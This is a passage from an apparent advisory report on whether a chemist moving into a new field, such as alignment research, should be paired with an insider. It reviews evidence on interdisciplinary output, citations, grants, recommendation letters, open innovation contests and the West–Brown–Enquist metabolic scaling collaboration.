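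Chowdhary and colleagues also found that papers with passing co-authors generally received fewer citations than papers written only by a group's permanent members. Team size is unlikely to explain this, because papers by larger teams usually receive more citations. A newcomer who joins an established group for one paper is a passing co-author, so she shouldn't expect the group's usual success. But groups may also keep their best ideas for themselves and invite others to join minor projects, in which case the visitors don't cause the lower citation counts.

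The evidence also doesn't show that partners should stay together as long as possible. Chowdhary and colleagues' method finds only partnerships that lasted, and they acknowledge that success may be what keeps people together. Even in these partnerships, papers from the first half had more impact on average than papers from the second. At the research facilities, too, the insider seemed to add most when the partnership was new.

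For the director, half a year of her colleague's time is probably too little, since it may end before the chemist has finished a paper. A commitment to the first two or three papers would give them time to learn each other's language, and they could then decide whether to continue.

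## How output, citations and grants fare when work crosses fields

Committing to two or three papers is worthwhile only if it spares the chemist some of the problems of working across fields. Such research can take longer to finish, journals may reject it, readers may be slow to notice it, and funders may refuse to pay for it. Her colleague could reduce some of these problems by doing research with her, and others perhaps just by vouching for her.

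Most of the evidence concerns interdisciplinary research, which combines material from several fields in one piece of work. Researchers can do this without changing field, as a biophysicist might, and a chemist who moves into neuroscience may write only ordinary neuroscience papers. The evidence applies best to the first years after a move, when researchers are most likely to combine fields because they are trying to use what they learned in the old one.

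### Fewer papers, more citations for each

In *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research*, Leahey (2018) summarizes research she published with Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko in 2017. They studied 854 scientists at 52 American university research centres that work with industry. The scientists had published about 32,000 articles by 2005. About 80% of them worked in science or engineering, and the rest in mathematics, computer science or the social sciences.

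The researchers scored each article from its reference list. Web of Science, a publication database, sorts journals into 244 subject categories, and the score depends on which categories an article cites, in what proportions, and how closely related they are:

score = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the references in category *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of categories *i* and *j*, which is high if other papers often cite the two together. The sum covers every pair of categories, including each category paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1.

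Suppose half of an article's references are to chemical engineering and half to civil engineering, and the similarity between the two is 0.6. The sum is 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.8, so the article scores 0.2. If the second half were to anthropology, with a similarity of 0.1, the score would be 0.45. An article that cites only two categories cannot score above 0.5.

In an earlier draft of the research, *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) report an average interdisciplinarity score of 0.62, which an article can reach only by spanning at least three categories. The categories are narrow (organic chemistry is one), so ordinary articles count as moderately interdisciplinary. Articles in *Science* and *Nature* averaged 0.71.

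Scientists whose score was 0.10 higher published 9.6% fewer articles over their careers, after adjustment for age, field, university and other factors. But those articles received 6.2% more citations on average. Together, these figures imply about 4% fewer total citations (0.904 × 1.062 ≈ 0.96). The draft also reports a slightly negative overall effect on citations once the lower output is taken into account.

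Scientists with higher scores also had more articles that were heavily cited and more that hardly anyone cited. Hill and colleagues found no such chance of unusual success among large pivots. Both findings could be true if combining distant material can help researchers who know the material, and the loss from changing field comes from not knowing it. That would favour working with a specialist in the new field. But the two studies also differ in their samples and adjustments, so the contrast is only weak evidence for this explanation.

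The same scientists published less in years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the lower output is not only due to less productive people choosing this kind of work. The comparison is rather crude, because a year's articles reflect work that may have started three years earlier. The researchers also left out 99 cases in which a scientist's articles for the year scored zero for interdisciplinarity. With those cases included, output was low at both the least and most interdisciplinary ends of the scale, since scores of zero occurred only when someone published very little.

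The draft also mentions a 2003 national survey of American university teachers, which comes closer to measuring a change of field. Teachers working outside the field of their doctorate reported fewer publications than those who had stayed in it.

### Whether the cost arises in the work or in review

Leahey (2017) concluded in *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* that the largest hurdle comes while authors are planning, coordinating and conducting the work. If so, a specialist in the new field has to take part in the research to reduce the loss of output. Adding the specialist's name to the manuscript might be enough if the loss came from sceptical reviewers instead.

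The strongest evidence for this is that the distance between fields matters more than their number. When Leahey and her co-authors counted the categories each scientist cited, ignoring how closely related they were, scientists who cited more categories published more. So did scientists who wrote about several fields in separate articles. Output fell only when people combined distant fields within the same article. A chemist can write one paper on catalysts and another on brain imaging without connecting them, but if she applies her work on catalysts to brain imaging in a single paper, she has to make the two fit together.

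The loss was also smaller for scientists who worked repeatedly with the same collaborators. This agrees with the advice to commit to more than one paper. But the collaborators may not have been insiders, and people who find each other easy to work with are also more likely to write a second paper.

In a survey covering 68 recent articles, researchers who wrote the more interdisciplinary ones tended to report less clear and more difficult communication within the team, and more trouble generating ideas. None of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the survey is weak evidence on its own.

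The evidence that reviewers are not to blame is weaker than the evidence that the work is hard. Leahey and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the scores of 711 articles in two journals and the time those articles spent under review. But the sample included only published articles, so it would miss any unfamiliar work that the journals quickly rejected. The two journals also had very similar average scores (0.64 and 0.59).

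A second test used manuscripts that 63 of the 854 scientists had posted online. Those that later appeared in journals were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that remained unpublished. The difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at authors with one published and one unpublished manuscript. This test is better evidence because it includes unpublished work, but it covers few authors. It also misses any manuscripts that scientists never finished because they expected difficulty publishing them, which may have happened.

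*Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) helps explain why Leahey and her co-authors saw no penalty in review. It covers manuscripts submitted to science and engineering journals, including those the journals rejected, and separates a manuscript's topic from its knowledge base (the work it cites), which most studies combine. Journals were more likely to accept manuscripts with an interdisciplinary knowledge base and less likely to accept those with an interdisciplinary topic.

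Leahey's score is calculated only from reference lists, so it measures the knowledge base, where no penalty would be expected. It could easily miss a penalty for combining topics. An editor may doubt that her readers want a manuscript about both catalysts and memory. If the manuscript is plainly about memory and uses chemistry for its method, she may see the chemistry as a strength.

An insider can help a newcomer with this. He knows which question in his field her result answers, and he can suggest that she begin with it. One conversation and a careful reading of her draft may be enough, without pairing. But a result that belongs to neither field may lose its point when she presents it as a contribution to one. The researchers observed which manuscripts succeeded, and did not test whether rewriting a manuscript this way would change its outcome.

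### Scholars who went back to being students

Leahey also describes interviews that she and David McBee held with early recipients of the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation's New Directions Fellowships, which pay for established humanities scholars to train in a second discipline for a year. These scholars resemble senior recruits more closely than most scientists in this literature do. Leahey and McBee selected 34 recipients in English, history and philosophy, and 18 agreed to take part. All already had tenure in their first discipline.

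Sixteen of the 18 spoke of the extra mental effort, and 14 said the work took more time. A philosopher who turned to law found more to read on any topic than he had time for. A historian said he knew neither his new subject nor how to study it. Another historian, who had learned theology, said she could follow the field much better than before but would not publish in one of its journals. One philosopher, though, had published several papers in science and medical journals.

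Researchers in the humanities seldom write together, so most of these scholars probably entered the new field alone. An insider could ease several of their difficulties with little effort, for example by telling the philosopher which ten cases to read first. One scholar looked for that kind of help, but a potential mentor in his second discipline turned him away, and he found the material too hard to teach himself quickly enough.

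He wanted a teacher rather than a co-author, which suggests that regular advice might have been enough for him. His case also shows that a specialist may say no, though a colleague on a laboratory director's payroll would find it harder to refuse the director. However, the interviews include no comparison between scholars who found a mentor and scholars who didn't, and a foundation had already picked the scholars interviewed as likely to succeed.

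Leahey and colleagues report in their draft that the loss of output was slightly larger for older scientists. The published research found that the loss was smaller in fields that were becoming more interdisciplinary, perhaps because such fields offer better training or more colleagues who have also crossed fields. Alignment research draws people from many disciplines, so the loss may be relatively small there.

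### Slow recognition

British evidence seems to contradict the American results on both counts. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) studied 44,419 grants that the seven British research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. Each council covers a broad area such as medicine, engineering or the arts. The study counted researchers as interdisciplinary if they had won grants from at least two councils, and compared them with those funded by only one.

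One study matched 958 pairs of grant leaders, one interdisciplinary and one not, who had similar records up to 2013, including the number and size of their grants and their institutions' total funding. Projects led by the interdisciplinary researchers produced about as many papers as the others, but those papers received fewer citations. Leahey and her co-authors had earlier found that interdisciplinary work was associated with fewer papers but more citations.

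The studies' results on output may differ because they held different things constant. Sun and colleagues counted papers per funded project, among people with similar funding. If working across fields lowers output partly by making projects slower to start or harder to finance, a comparison of funded projects will leave out that part of the effect.

The studies may differ on citations because they counted them over different lengths of time. Sun and colleagues counted citations for five years after publication. Leahey and colleagues counted them up to 2010 for articles published by 2005, many of them much earlier. They found the same advantage when they looked at articles from 2001 and 2002 alone.

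In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan provide evidence of such a delay. They called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant areas. Highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first few years, but more likely in the long run. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and much of their eventual recognition came from other fields.

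A slow start in citations matters a good deal to a recruit on a three-year contract. If the director judges the chemist by the citations she has when her contract ends, her most original paper may look like her worst. The insider may help more by judging the paper than by publicizing it. He can read it and tell the director whether it is good before the citations arrive, but he can hardly make other fields notice it sooner, since his contacts are in his own. Delay can't explain every disappointing result, though, since Hill and colleagues found that the penalty for large pivots was about the same after ten years as after two.

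Evidence from computer science should be especially useful for alignment research. In *Diversity of Expertise is Key to Scientific Impact*, Salatino, Angioni and colleagues (2023) examined 114,203 computer science papers from 2010 to 2015. They listed the topics each author had worked on in the previous five years and counted two extremes: teams in which at least two authors had no topics in common, and teams in which all the authors had the same profile. The first kind outnumbered the second by 12 to 1 among papers with two to four citations, and by 94 to 1 among papers with 150 or more.

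The apparent advantage of mixed teams comes almost entirely from the weak results of teams whose authors were alike, which wrote 3.2% of the least cited papers and 0.4% of the most cited. Teams with two authors who had nothing in common did no better than average, writing 39% of the least cited papers and 37% of the most cited.

Salatino and colleagues also counted the groups of authors with similar expertise in each team, and found that papers by teams with many such groups received more citations. They did not adjust for team size. Larger teams tend to contain more of these groups, and their papers usually receive more citations anyway. The results therefore give a director little reason to expect more citations from pairing a recruit with someone from a distant part of computing.

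### Winning grants

In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (2016), Bromham, Dinnage and Hua examined how interdisciplinary projects fare with funders. They analysed more than 18,000 proposals, both successful and unsuccessful, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years.

Applicants to the council assign their proposals to fields and state what share of the work belongs to each. The fields form a tree, with broad divisions branching into successively narrower groups. Bromham and her co-authors scored proposals by adapting a measure that biologists use for the variety of species on an evolutionary tree. The score depends on how far apart a proposal's fields are on the tree and how evenly the work is divided between them. A proposal divided equally between organic chemistry and history scores high. The score is lower if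 history makes up only 5% of the work, and it is also low for an equal split between organic and inorganic chemistry, which are close together on the tree.

Proposals with higher scores were less likely to be funded, even after adjustment for main field, type of institution and number of collaborators. The number of collaborators is the most relevant of these to pairing, but it does not show what any of them know. The tests of new co-authors among scientists who pivot have the same limitation.

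The measure also describes only the proposed work, not the applicant's past. A project entirely within neuroscience scores zero, however little neuroscience the chemist proposing it knows. The Australian results therefore concern the kind of project a switcher is likely to propose, and her lack of a record in the field may reduce her chance of funding further.

The lower success may not come from reviewers marking down what they don't know. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) reports an experiment in which 142 medical researchers each scored 15 of 150 research proposals. The organisers assigned the proposals at random and removed the applicants' names. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise than to those further from it. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

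Specialists may be harsher because they see more of the faults or because they dislike competition. Either way, a project that spans two fields should benefit somewhat from reviewers who know only half of it. If such proposals still fail more often, it may be because they are novel, or because panels that have to agree on a ranking favour proposals that at least one member will argue hard for. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because its reviewers scored proposals separately.

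Specialists in her new field will probably be the chemist's toughest readers. The reviewers did not know who had applied, so a respected partner's reputation could not have changed these scores, but his knowledge could have if he had found the proposal's faults before they did.

The long-term results from Britain are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues matched 709 pairs of investigators on their records from 2006 to 2010, this time including the papers and citations from their grants. From 2011 to 2018, the investigators funded by several councils won more and larger grants than those funded by one.

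Sun and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the Australian results, because they had no data on rejected proposals. An investigator who submits ten proposals and succeeds with 20% of them wins 2 grants on average. One who submits sixteen and succeeds with 15% wins 2.4, even though reviewers are less favourable to that investigator's proposals. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that interdisciplinary investigators become better at attracting money, but their data are also consistent with those investigators submitting more proposals.

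A more serious difficulty is that an investigator has to win grants from two councils to count as interdisciplinary. A chemist who applies to the medical council and fails is still counted as funded by one council. The interdisciplinary group, which did well, therefore excludes everyone who tried to cross and was refused. Also, the more grants a person wins, the more likely it is that one comes from a second council. If grants from the later period helped decide who counted as interdisciplinary, some of the group's later success would be built into the definition.

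In the British data, investigators funded by several councils had more collaborators than those funded by one, and their collaborators had less often worked with one another. Sun and colleagues measured the second difference with a score that compares the number of links among a person's collaborators with the number possible. The score is 1 if none of the collaborators have worked together. If an investigator has five collaborators, and two of the ten possible pairs have worked together, the score is 1 − (4/5) × (2/10) = 0.84.

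The difference in scores was largest among investigators with many grants. This could be because they succeeded in several fields by finding partners in each, or because their success attracted partners from many fields. Sun and colleagues did not examine whether the partners knew the second field before the investigator arrived in it.

### What a letter can do

Admissions committees, like funders, judge people before they have done the work, so an endorsement from someone in the new field should matter a great deal to them. Among the doctoral applicants whom Xiang and colleagues studied, a recommender who published in the target field appeared to offset about three-quarters of the penalty for changing subject. This estimate uses their main measure of distance, which compares the language of research in the two subjects. They repeated the analysis with two other measures, one based on how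 often applicants make a given move and one that treats every change of subject alike.

| Measure of the move | Penalty without such a recommender (percentage points) | Penalty with one (percentage points) | Share offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the two subjects | 1.07 | 0.27 | 74% |
| How often applicants make the move | 1.4 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Any change of subject | 1.7 | 0.4 | 76% |

The three results agree well, but they do not independently confirm one another because they come from almost the same 81,000 applications. On the main measure, the offset for an average move is 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error from a worsening of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.8. Such a recommender might therefore make no difference to the penalty or more than remove it. On the other two measures, the margin of error excludes zero.

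Applicants who stay in their subject also benefit from a recommender in the field. The coefficients imply that having one raises their chance of admission by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.9 points for an applicant making an average move. More than half of the mover's gain therefore doesn't depend on changing field. Similarly, part of the American inventors' gain from an expert colleague came from having any colleague.

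The definition of a recommender in the target field is also loose. Xiang and colleagues sorted recommenders into 27 broad areas but measured applicants' moves between 254 narrower subjects. Physics and astronomy share a broad area, so a physics student who applies in astronomy with a letter from her physics professor counts as having an insider's support. The same problem arises between history and political science. When applicants move within a broad area, the supposed insider may therefore come from the field they are leaving. The estimate may reflect which moves committees regard as natural as much as who wrote the letter.

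Even the penalty is less certain when applicants are compared with themselves. Some people apply to several programmes in the same year, at different distances from their last degree. Among their 9,575 applications, the estimated penalty on the main measure was somewhat smaller and could have been due to chance, but it was statistically significant on the other two.

The later records of enrolled students offer a rough check on whether committees were right to be cautious. At any point in the programme, a student who had made an average move was 10.7% less likely to be graduating than one who had not moved (margin of error about 1% to 19%). The two groups published about the same amount on average, and their papers received about as many citations.

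Admitted students who had changed field did no better than their classmates, which suggests that at least some of the committees' caution was justified. If committees had simply been prejudiced, they would have admitted only the strongest of these students, who should then have outperformed their classmates. This check is imperfect, because a student may take longer for reasons unrelated to ability, such as extra courses in the new subject. An unfair standard could also affect applicants near the borderline without showing up in the average.

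It would be more useful to compare movers who had an insider's letter with movers who did not. If the letters gave the committee accurate information about applicants' preparation, movers who had one should later graduate about as quickly as students who never moved. If the letters helped only because of the writer's reputation, these movers should struggle as much as other movers. Xiang and colleagues report how such letters relate to admission but not to graduation or publications.

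Without that comparison, a director should not treat the three-quarters figure as the value of an insider, because it measures how much an insider's support changes other people's judgement of a newcomer. The insider can write a letter of support in an afternoon, and can write one for every recruit in the laboratory. The letter does not speed up the slow work of combining distant material in one paper, to which Leahey and her co-authors attribute most of the lost output.

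Endorsement and collaboration are easy to confuse in a grant application, because the colleague's name appears on it whether he plans to spend two days a week on the project or none. If he signs as co-investigator and then returns to his own work, the chemist has only his endorsement, and the project may win funding but still stall in the first year. Before the application goes in, the director can ask him which part of the research he will do himself.

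## Outsiders who succeeded without insiders

If the colleague refuses to help, the chemist may still succeed. Outsiders have solved problems that specialists could not, and they have brought new ideas into areas of medicine after a leading specialist died. Most seem to have worked without a partner from the field, so their success is the best evidence that the director can leave the chemist to work alone.

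### Problems that companies could not solve

InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly, let firms post scientific problems online and offer a prize for a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems posted by 26 firms. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after several years of work. Up to 80,000 people had registered with the site. Of these, 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted a solution. The firms judged 49 of the problems (29.5%) solved and awarded prizes to 59 people.

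Leading toxicologists inside and outside one firm could not work out what an abnormality in a drug study meant for the drug's safety. After the firm posted the problem, a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved it within weeks, using methods common in her field. In another contest, prizes for different solutions to the same problem about a food-grade polymer went to an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

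In a survey of entrants, about five in six winners said they had consulted nobody outside their team, and only about one in eleven had a team.

The survey also asked entrants to rate the problem from 1, inside their field of expertise, to 7, outside it. The further outside their field they rated it, the more likely they were to win. The raw figures imply that about 9% of those who answered 1 had won, compared with about 18% of those who answered 7. Both figures overstate the success rate among all entrants, because winners were twice as likely as losers to reply, but the ratio should be roughly right. After adjusting for effort, familiarity with similar problems and the decision to enter, Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, though their coefficients suggest they mean 3.3 percentage points.

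This estimate comes from only 39 winners and is fragile. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out entries by teams, chance alone would have produced a result as strong about one time in nine. Few entrants had come from very distant fields. The average distance rating was 2.9, where 4 meant the boundary of the entrant's field. But even finding that distance made no difference would be striking, because scientific papers do worse on average the further their authors move.

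### What the insiders had already done

Insiders had done much of the work before any outsider saw the problem. A firm's scientists and InnoCentive's staff wrote a two- or three-page statement explaining the background and what a solution had to achieve. One problem was to find an enzyme stabilizer that worked at high pH. A chemist could start on that without knowing anything about the firm's industry or why the stabilizer mattered.

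The firm's scientists then judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, so an outsider did not need a reputation or a respected co-author. The contests thus removed two of a newcomer's main obstacles, choosing a worthwhile question and getting specialists to take the answer seriously. This was not pairing, because the winner never worked with the firm's scientists, but the winner still depended on them.

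The way firms chose problems also favoured outsiders. Suppose a firm has 100 problems. Chemists can solve 80 of them, and physicists can solve 20, spread evenly across the 100. The firm's chemists solve theirs, and the firm posts the other 20. Physicists then solve four of these, while chemists elsewhere, who know much the same methods, solve perhaps one. The physicists look far better, although chemists could solve four times as many of the original problems. Outsiders have no such advantage on questions that insiders have hardly tried.

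A firm could also draw on many people, whereas the director is recruiting one. The 166 problems attracted about 1,640 entries, and 75 of them won, fewer than one in twenty. Entrants reported spending about 40 hours each, or well over 1,000 hours for every problem solved. Most of those hours were unpaid, because the firms paid only for success.

Variety among the entrants seems to have mattered more than their number. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier analysis of the same contests, found that a problem was considerably more likely to be solved if its entrants had a wider range of scientific interests as a group, while the number of entries made no significant difference. Problems were also more likely to be solved when each entrant had few interests. The best pool therefore consisted of narrow specialists from many fields,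 which a director cannot reproduce by hiring one excellent chemist.

The entrants had also chosen their problems. About 93% of the people who opened a problem statement never submitted anything, many presumably because they saw no way to solve it. Jeppesen and Lakhani therefore warn against concluding that the most distant experts are best. They suspect that the chance of winning would eventually fall with distance if people who knew nothing useful entered too. The survey also favoured successful entries, because it asked past winners only about a winning entry.

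Outsiders did well in these contests, yet extreme successes are rarer among scientists' large pivots. The difference may be that contestants could choose their problems. Nearly three-quarters of winners built on existing solutions, often their own. They could read a problem and enter only if they recognised that a method they already knew would work. A scientist who changes field usually commits herself before she knows which of its problems her methods fit.

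The contests didn't test whether an outsider would have done better working with an insider, because InnoCentive kept entrants apart and the firms anonymous. Lakhani and colleagues suggest that people from different fields might solve more problems if they worked together.

### After the death of a leading scientist

Firms invited outsiders to enter these contests. In ordinary research, nobody has to invite outsiders, and a dominant specialist may discourage them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

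For each star, they took the papers from the last five years of the star's life that listed the star as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. A program then compared titles, abstracts and keywords to find similar articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. The articles related to one paper made up a subfield. For example, Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was the last author of a 1998 paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. The program found 72 related articles.

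To estimate what would have happened had Herskowitz lived, the researchers looked for papers in the same journal and year by stars of similar age who survived. The papers also had to have a similar number of authors and citations. One match was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. If publications related to the yeast paper grew faster after 2003, relative to their earlier levels, than those related to Perelson's, the researchers would attribute the difference to Herskowitz's death.

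They did this for 3,076 subfields that lost a star and 31,142 that did not. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand, and the main results also held when the star died suddenly and had no time to arrange a succession. This is much stronger evidence of cause than comparing fields with more or fewer dominant figures.

After a star researcher died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise amounts to only about one extra paper every three or four years in a typical subfield, because these subfields are tiny. But the extra papers were unusually well cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the 1% most cited rose by about 38%, while the number in the less-cited half hardly changed.

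Most of the people behind this growth had not published in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but tended to cite recent research, mostly from outside the subfield. Newcomers who had not learned the star's way of doing things wrote papers that other scientists found valuable, as someone who opposes pairing would expect.

### How a star's circle keeps outsiders away

Stars do not seem to have blocked newcomers directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on a panel judging grant applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. The growth after a death was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were mainly reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield.

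The star's former collaborators may continue to discourage them. Among subfields of the more eminent stars, Azoulay and colleagues compared those below and above the midpoint on several measures of how closed the subfield was. Their estimates imply the following changes in papers by people who had never worked with the star:

| Measure | Below the midpoint | Above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the subfield's papers | +22% | +7% |
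| How tightly its authors collaborate with one another | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators (a sign of influence at journals) | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | +14% | −8% |

The differences in every row are in the same direction, but several could be due to chance. The fall in the last row is especially uncertain because it is based on fewer than a tenth of the subfields. No outside event, such as a death, determined which stars had powerful friends, so closed subfields may also have been less attractive for other reasons.

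*The Social Abduction of Science (2021)* states the result more strongly, claiming that outsiders did not arrive where the star's collaborators kept control of journals or funding. The table suggests instead that fewer arrived, except perhaps where collaborators sat on grant panels.

The preprint website arXiv has a more formal barrier, a rule that newcomers need an endorsement. It tightened this rule in January 2026. According to *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science* (2026), the number of newcomers then fell by 21.4% in computer science and by nearly half in quantitative biology and economics, but hardly changed in physics or mathematics. These figures don't measure the quality of the newcomers' work, so the rule may have excluded bad papers as well as good ones. A newcomer can satisfy such a rule with an insider's endorsement alone.

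### Whether the newcomers were really alone

Many of the scientists who entered a subfield after its star died had moved much less far than a catalysis chemist who takes up neuroscience. The median subfield contained only 58 papers when its star died, so a yeast biologist who had never written about spores could count as an outsider to the subfield around Herskowitz's paper. The result also held when Azoulay and colleagues compared newcomers' earlier work with all of a star's subfields together, but even those subfields cover only the area around one laboratory's recent papers.

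It is also hard to know whether these scientists had partners. When a paper had several identifiable authors, Azoulay and colleagues classified it by the author whose earlier work was closest to the subfield. A paper by a newcomer and an established specialist would therefore count as an insider's, so such pairs probably don't explain the growth among outsiders.

However, they could identify only people who were on the faculty of American medical schools or had NIH grants. If a newcomer in Boston worked with a specialist in Paris or at a drug company, the paper would look like the work of an outsider alone. The evidence therefore suggests that many newcomers worked without an insider, but can't show how many.

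The deaths removed dominant scientists from their subfields, so they don't show whether newcomers do better with a partner. An outsider may do better without a famous opponent and better still with a helpful specialist. Collaborators of the scientists who died published much less in the subfield afterwards, which fits the idea that an insider helps the people who work with him. But they may equally have lost interest in the subject or moved to other work.

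Azoulay and colleagues found no rise in newcomers' total output, which implies that the new papers replaced work the newcomers would have done in other subfields. They also caution that a dominant group may be useful when a field is young, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's results. Their data come from established life sciences, so the study cannot test this and offers little guidance on whether a young field such as alignment research needs more or fewer dominant figures.

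If the director does pair the chemist with an insider, a specialist who has already criticised the field's standard methods might be a better choice than a former student of its leading figure. Both may know the methods thoroughly, but the former student may also have a career invested in them and might press the chemist harder to conform.

### When working alone is defensible

In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea to a specified accuracy. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, thought only an astronomical method could work. The practical solution was a clock made by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire. Jeppesen and Lakhani use the story to introduce the idea behind InnoCentive's contests. Harrison's case has two of the three features that best justify working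 without an insider, a clear problem and insiders committed to one approach. It lacks the third, an easy and trusted test, because trying the clock took a long sea voyage and the board did not accept the results as conclusive.

Harrison knew exactly what his clock had to achieve. An outsider with a goal that clear doesn't need a partner to tell her which questions matter. But defining a problem that clearly usually requires people who know the field. The director could ask the colleague to spend a few days writing a problem statement like those on InnoCentive, then let the chemist work alone. If nobody can yet say what an answer would look like, finding the right question is a large part of the research, and an outsider will find it much harder to work without an insider.

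A test is useful to an outsider when it is quick enough to repeat and people trust the result. If the chemist can try an idea in an afternoon, she can find out for herself which of her ten ideas are hopeless. When each trial takes a year, a specialist who can guess which two to try may save her about eight years. She may also be right but convince no one if others don't trust the test. An outsider who challenges a star's approach needs a result that even the star's friends would have to accept.

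Working alone is most attractive when specialists are committed to an approach that may be wrong, because a partner from the field would probably steer the newcomer towards it. Specialists may agree because they are right, but years of failed attempts are a sign that they aren't, as with the problems that firms posted on InnoCentive. Another sign is that the leading group's work is in decline. The subfields that grew most after a star scientist died were those where the star had already been losing momentum.

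Insiders who are committed to one approach may also build that approach into the test. If Parliament had offered its prize for better astronomical tables, Harrison's clock could not have won, however well it kept time. So if the colleague writes the chemist's problem statement, it should specify the result she must achieve but not the method.

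## A physicist and two ecologists: the theory of metabolic scaling

Publication records can show that a newcomer worked with a specialist, but they seldom show what the specialist did. Much fuller accounts exist of the partnership between Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist. West was a particle physicist in his fifties who led a research group at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, so he was more like a senior recruit than most of the people in the large studies are. Brown was an established ecologist at the University of New Mexico, and Enquist was his graduate student.

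They worked on why metabolic rate, the energy an animal needs each day, rises roughly as body mass to the power 3/4. Biologists had known this pattern, called Kleiber's law, for sixty years without agreeing on its cause. In an interview, *Geoffrey West Finds the Physical Laws Embedded in Human Cities* (Greenwood, 2012), West gives the example of a whale, which is about 100 million times as heavy as a shrew but needs only about a million times as much energy. If metabolic rate were proportional to the area of an animal's skin, the power would be 2/3, and the whale would need only about 215,000 times as much.

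### Stuck on both sides

Both sides first tried to solve the problem without the other, according to Whitfield's *In the Beat of a Heart* (2006), which is based partly on interviews with all three. West turned to biology after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, which left particle physicists with little prospect of major new results for a decade. He wondered what determines how long people live, which led him to metabolic rate. He studied in the evenings and at weekends, partly from his children's school textbooks, because the laboratory's library held little except physics. He then designed a branching network of blood vessels to calculate metabolic rate, but it barely resembled a real circulatory system. He realised that he didn't understand blood vessels well enough and that some of his mathematics and physics was also wrong.

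Enquist had collected published measurements of how fast water flows through plants. The flow rose as plant mass to the power 0.733, very close to 3/4. He and Brown suspected that the networks that carry fluids around plants and animals explained this, but every network they designed gave a power of 2/3. Brown, who called himself a "mathematical cripple", decided they needed help.

These failures are the closest available comparison group, but a weak one. The joint project came later, had more people and benefited from everything the three had learned separately. West had already noticed some of his own mistakes and might have corrected them without an ecologist.

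Accounts of how they met differ slightly. Cartlidge reports in *Yeah, but what about the crayfish?* that Brown telephoned West on the recommendation of a mutual acquaintance. West told Greenwood that the call came from Mike Simmons, vice president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre without departments where West was a visiting fellow. In an October 1997 recording in Web of Stories' *Achievements of the Institute*, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann also thought that Simmons had introduced them, but wasn't certain. In every version, a mutual acquaintance connected them. They had been working on the same problem about sixty miles apart. At Harvard, too, meetings mainly helped researchers who already shared a subject.

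### Every Friday from nine to three

They met in the autumn of 1995 and began to work together on Fridays. West (2014), in *A Theoretical Physicist's Journey into Biology*, recalls sessions from about 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., with only short breaks. This was a large commitment, because he and Brown both ran research groups elsewhere. Brown and Enquist had to explain to him what a species is, and they taught him about natural selection, physiology and anatomy, all of which he found "embarrassingly foreign".

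West told Whitfield that at first he often left Santa Fe thinking the collaboration was hopeless, because the ecologists didn't understand anything and he didn't know what they were talking about. After a couple of months, they felt they could understand one another.

An adviser with no stake in the result might well have given up during those months. West told Cartlidge that such a collaboration should be like a marriage in 1901, when people went in thinking divorce very unlikely. But he said this after his own collaboration had succeeded. Scientists who give up on a partner after two months of confusion don't usually get interviewed about it, so nobody knows how often persistence is a waste of time.

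The theory took about a year of intense work, and the paper appeared in *Science* in April 1997, roughly eighteen months after the first meeting. Meeting for six hours every Friday for a year takes each person about 300 hours, not counting work between meetings. A colleague who worked with the chemist full-time for half a year would spend over 1,000 hours, but West and his partners did not yet have their theory after half a year. If their experience is any guide, the director should offer the chemist one day a week of the colleague's time for eighteen months, which would take less of the colleague's time than six months of full-time work.

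West seems to have retained the biology he was taught. In Symmetry's *The scale of things*, Brown says he was most impressed by how much biology West had learned, which let West apply physics to it realistically.

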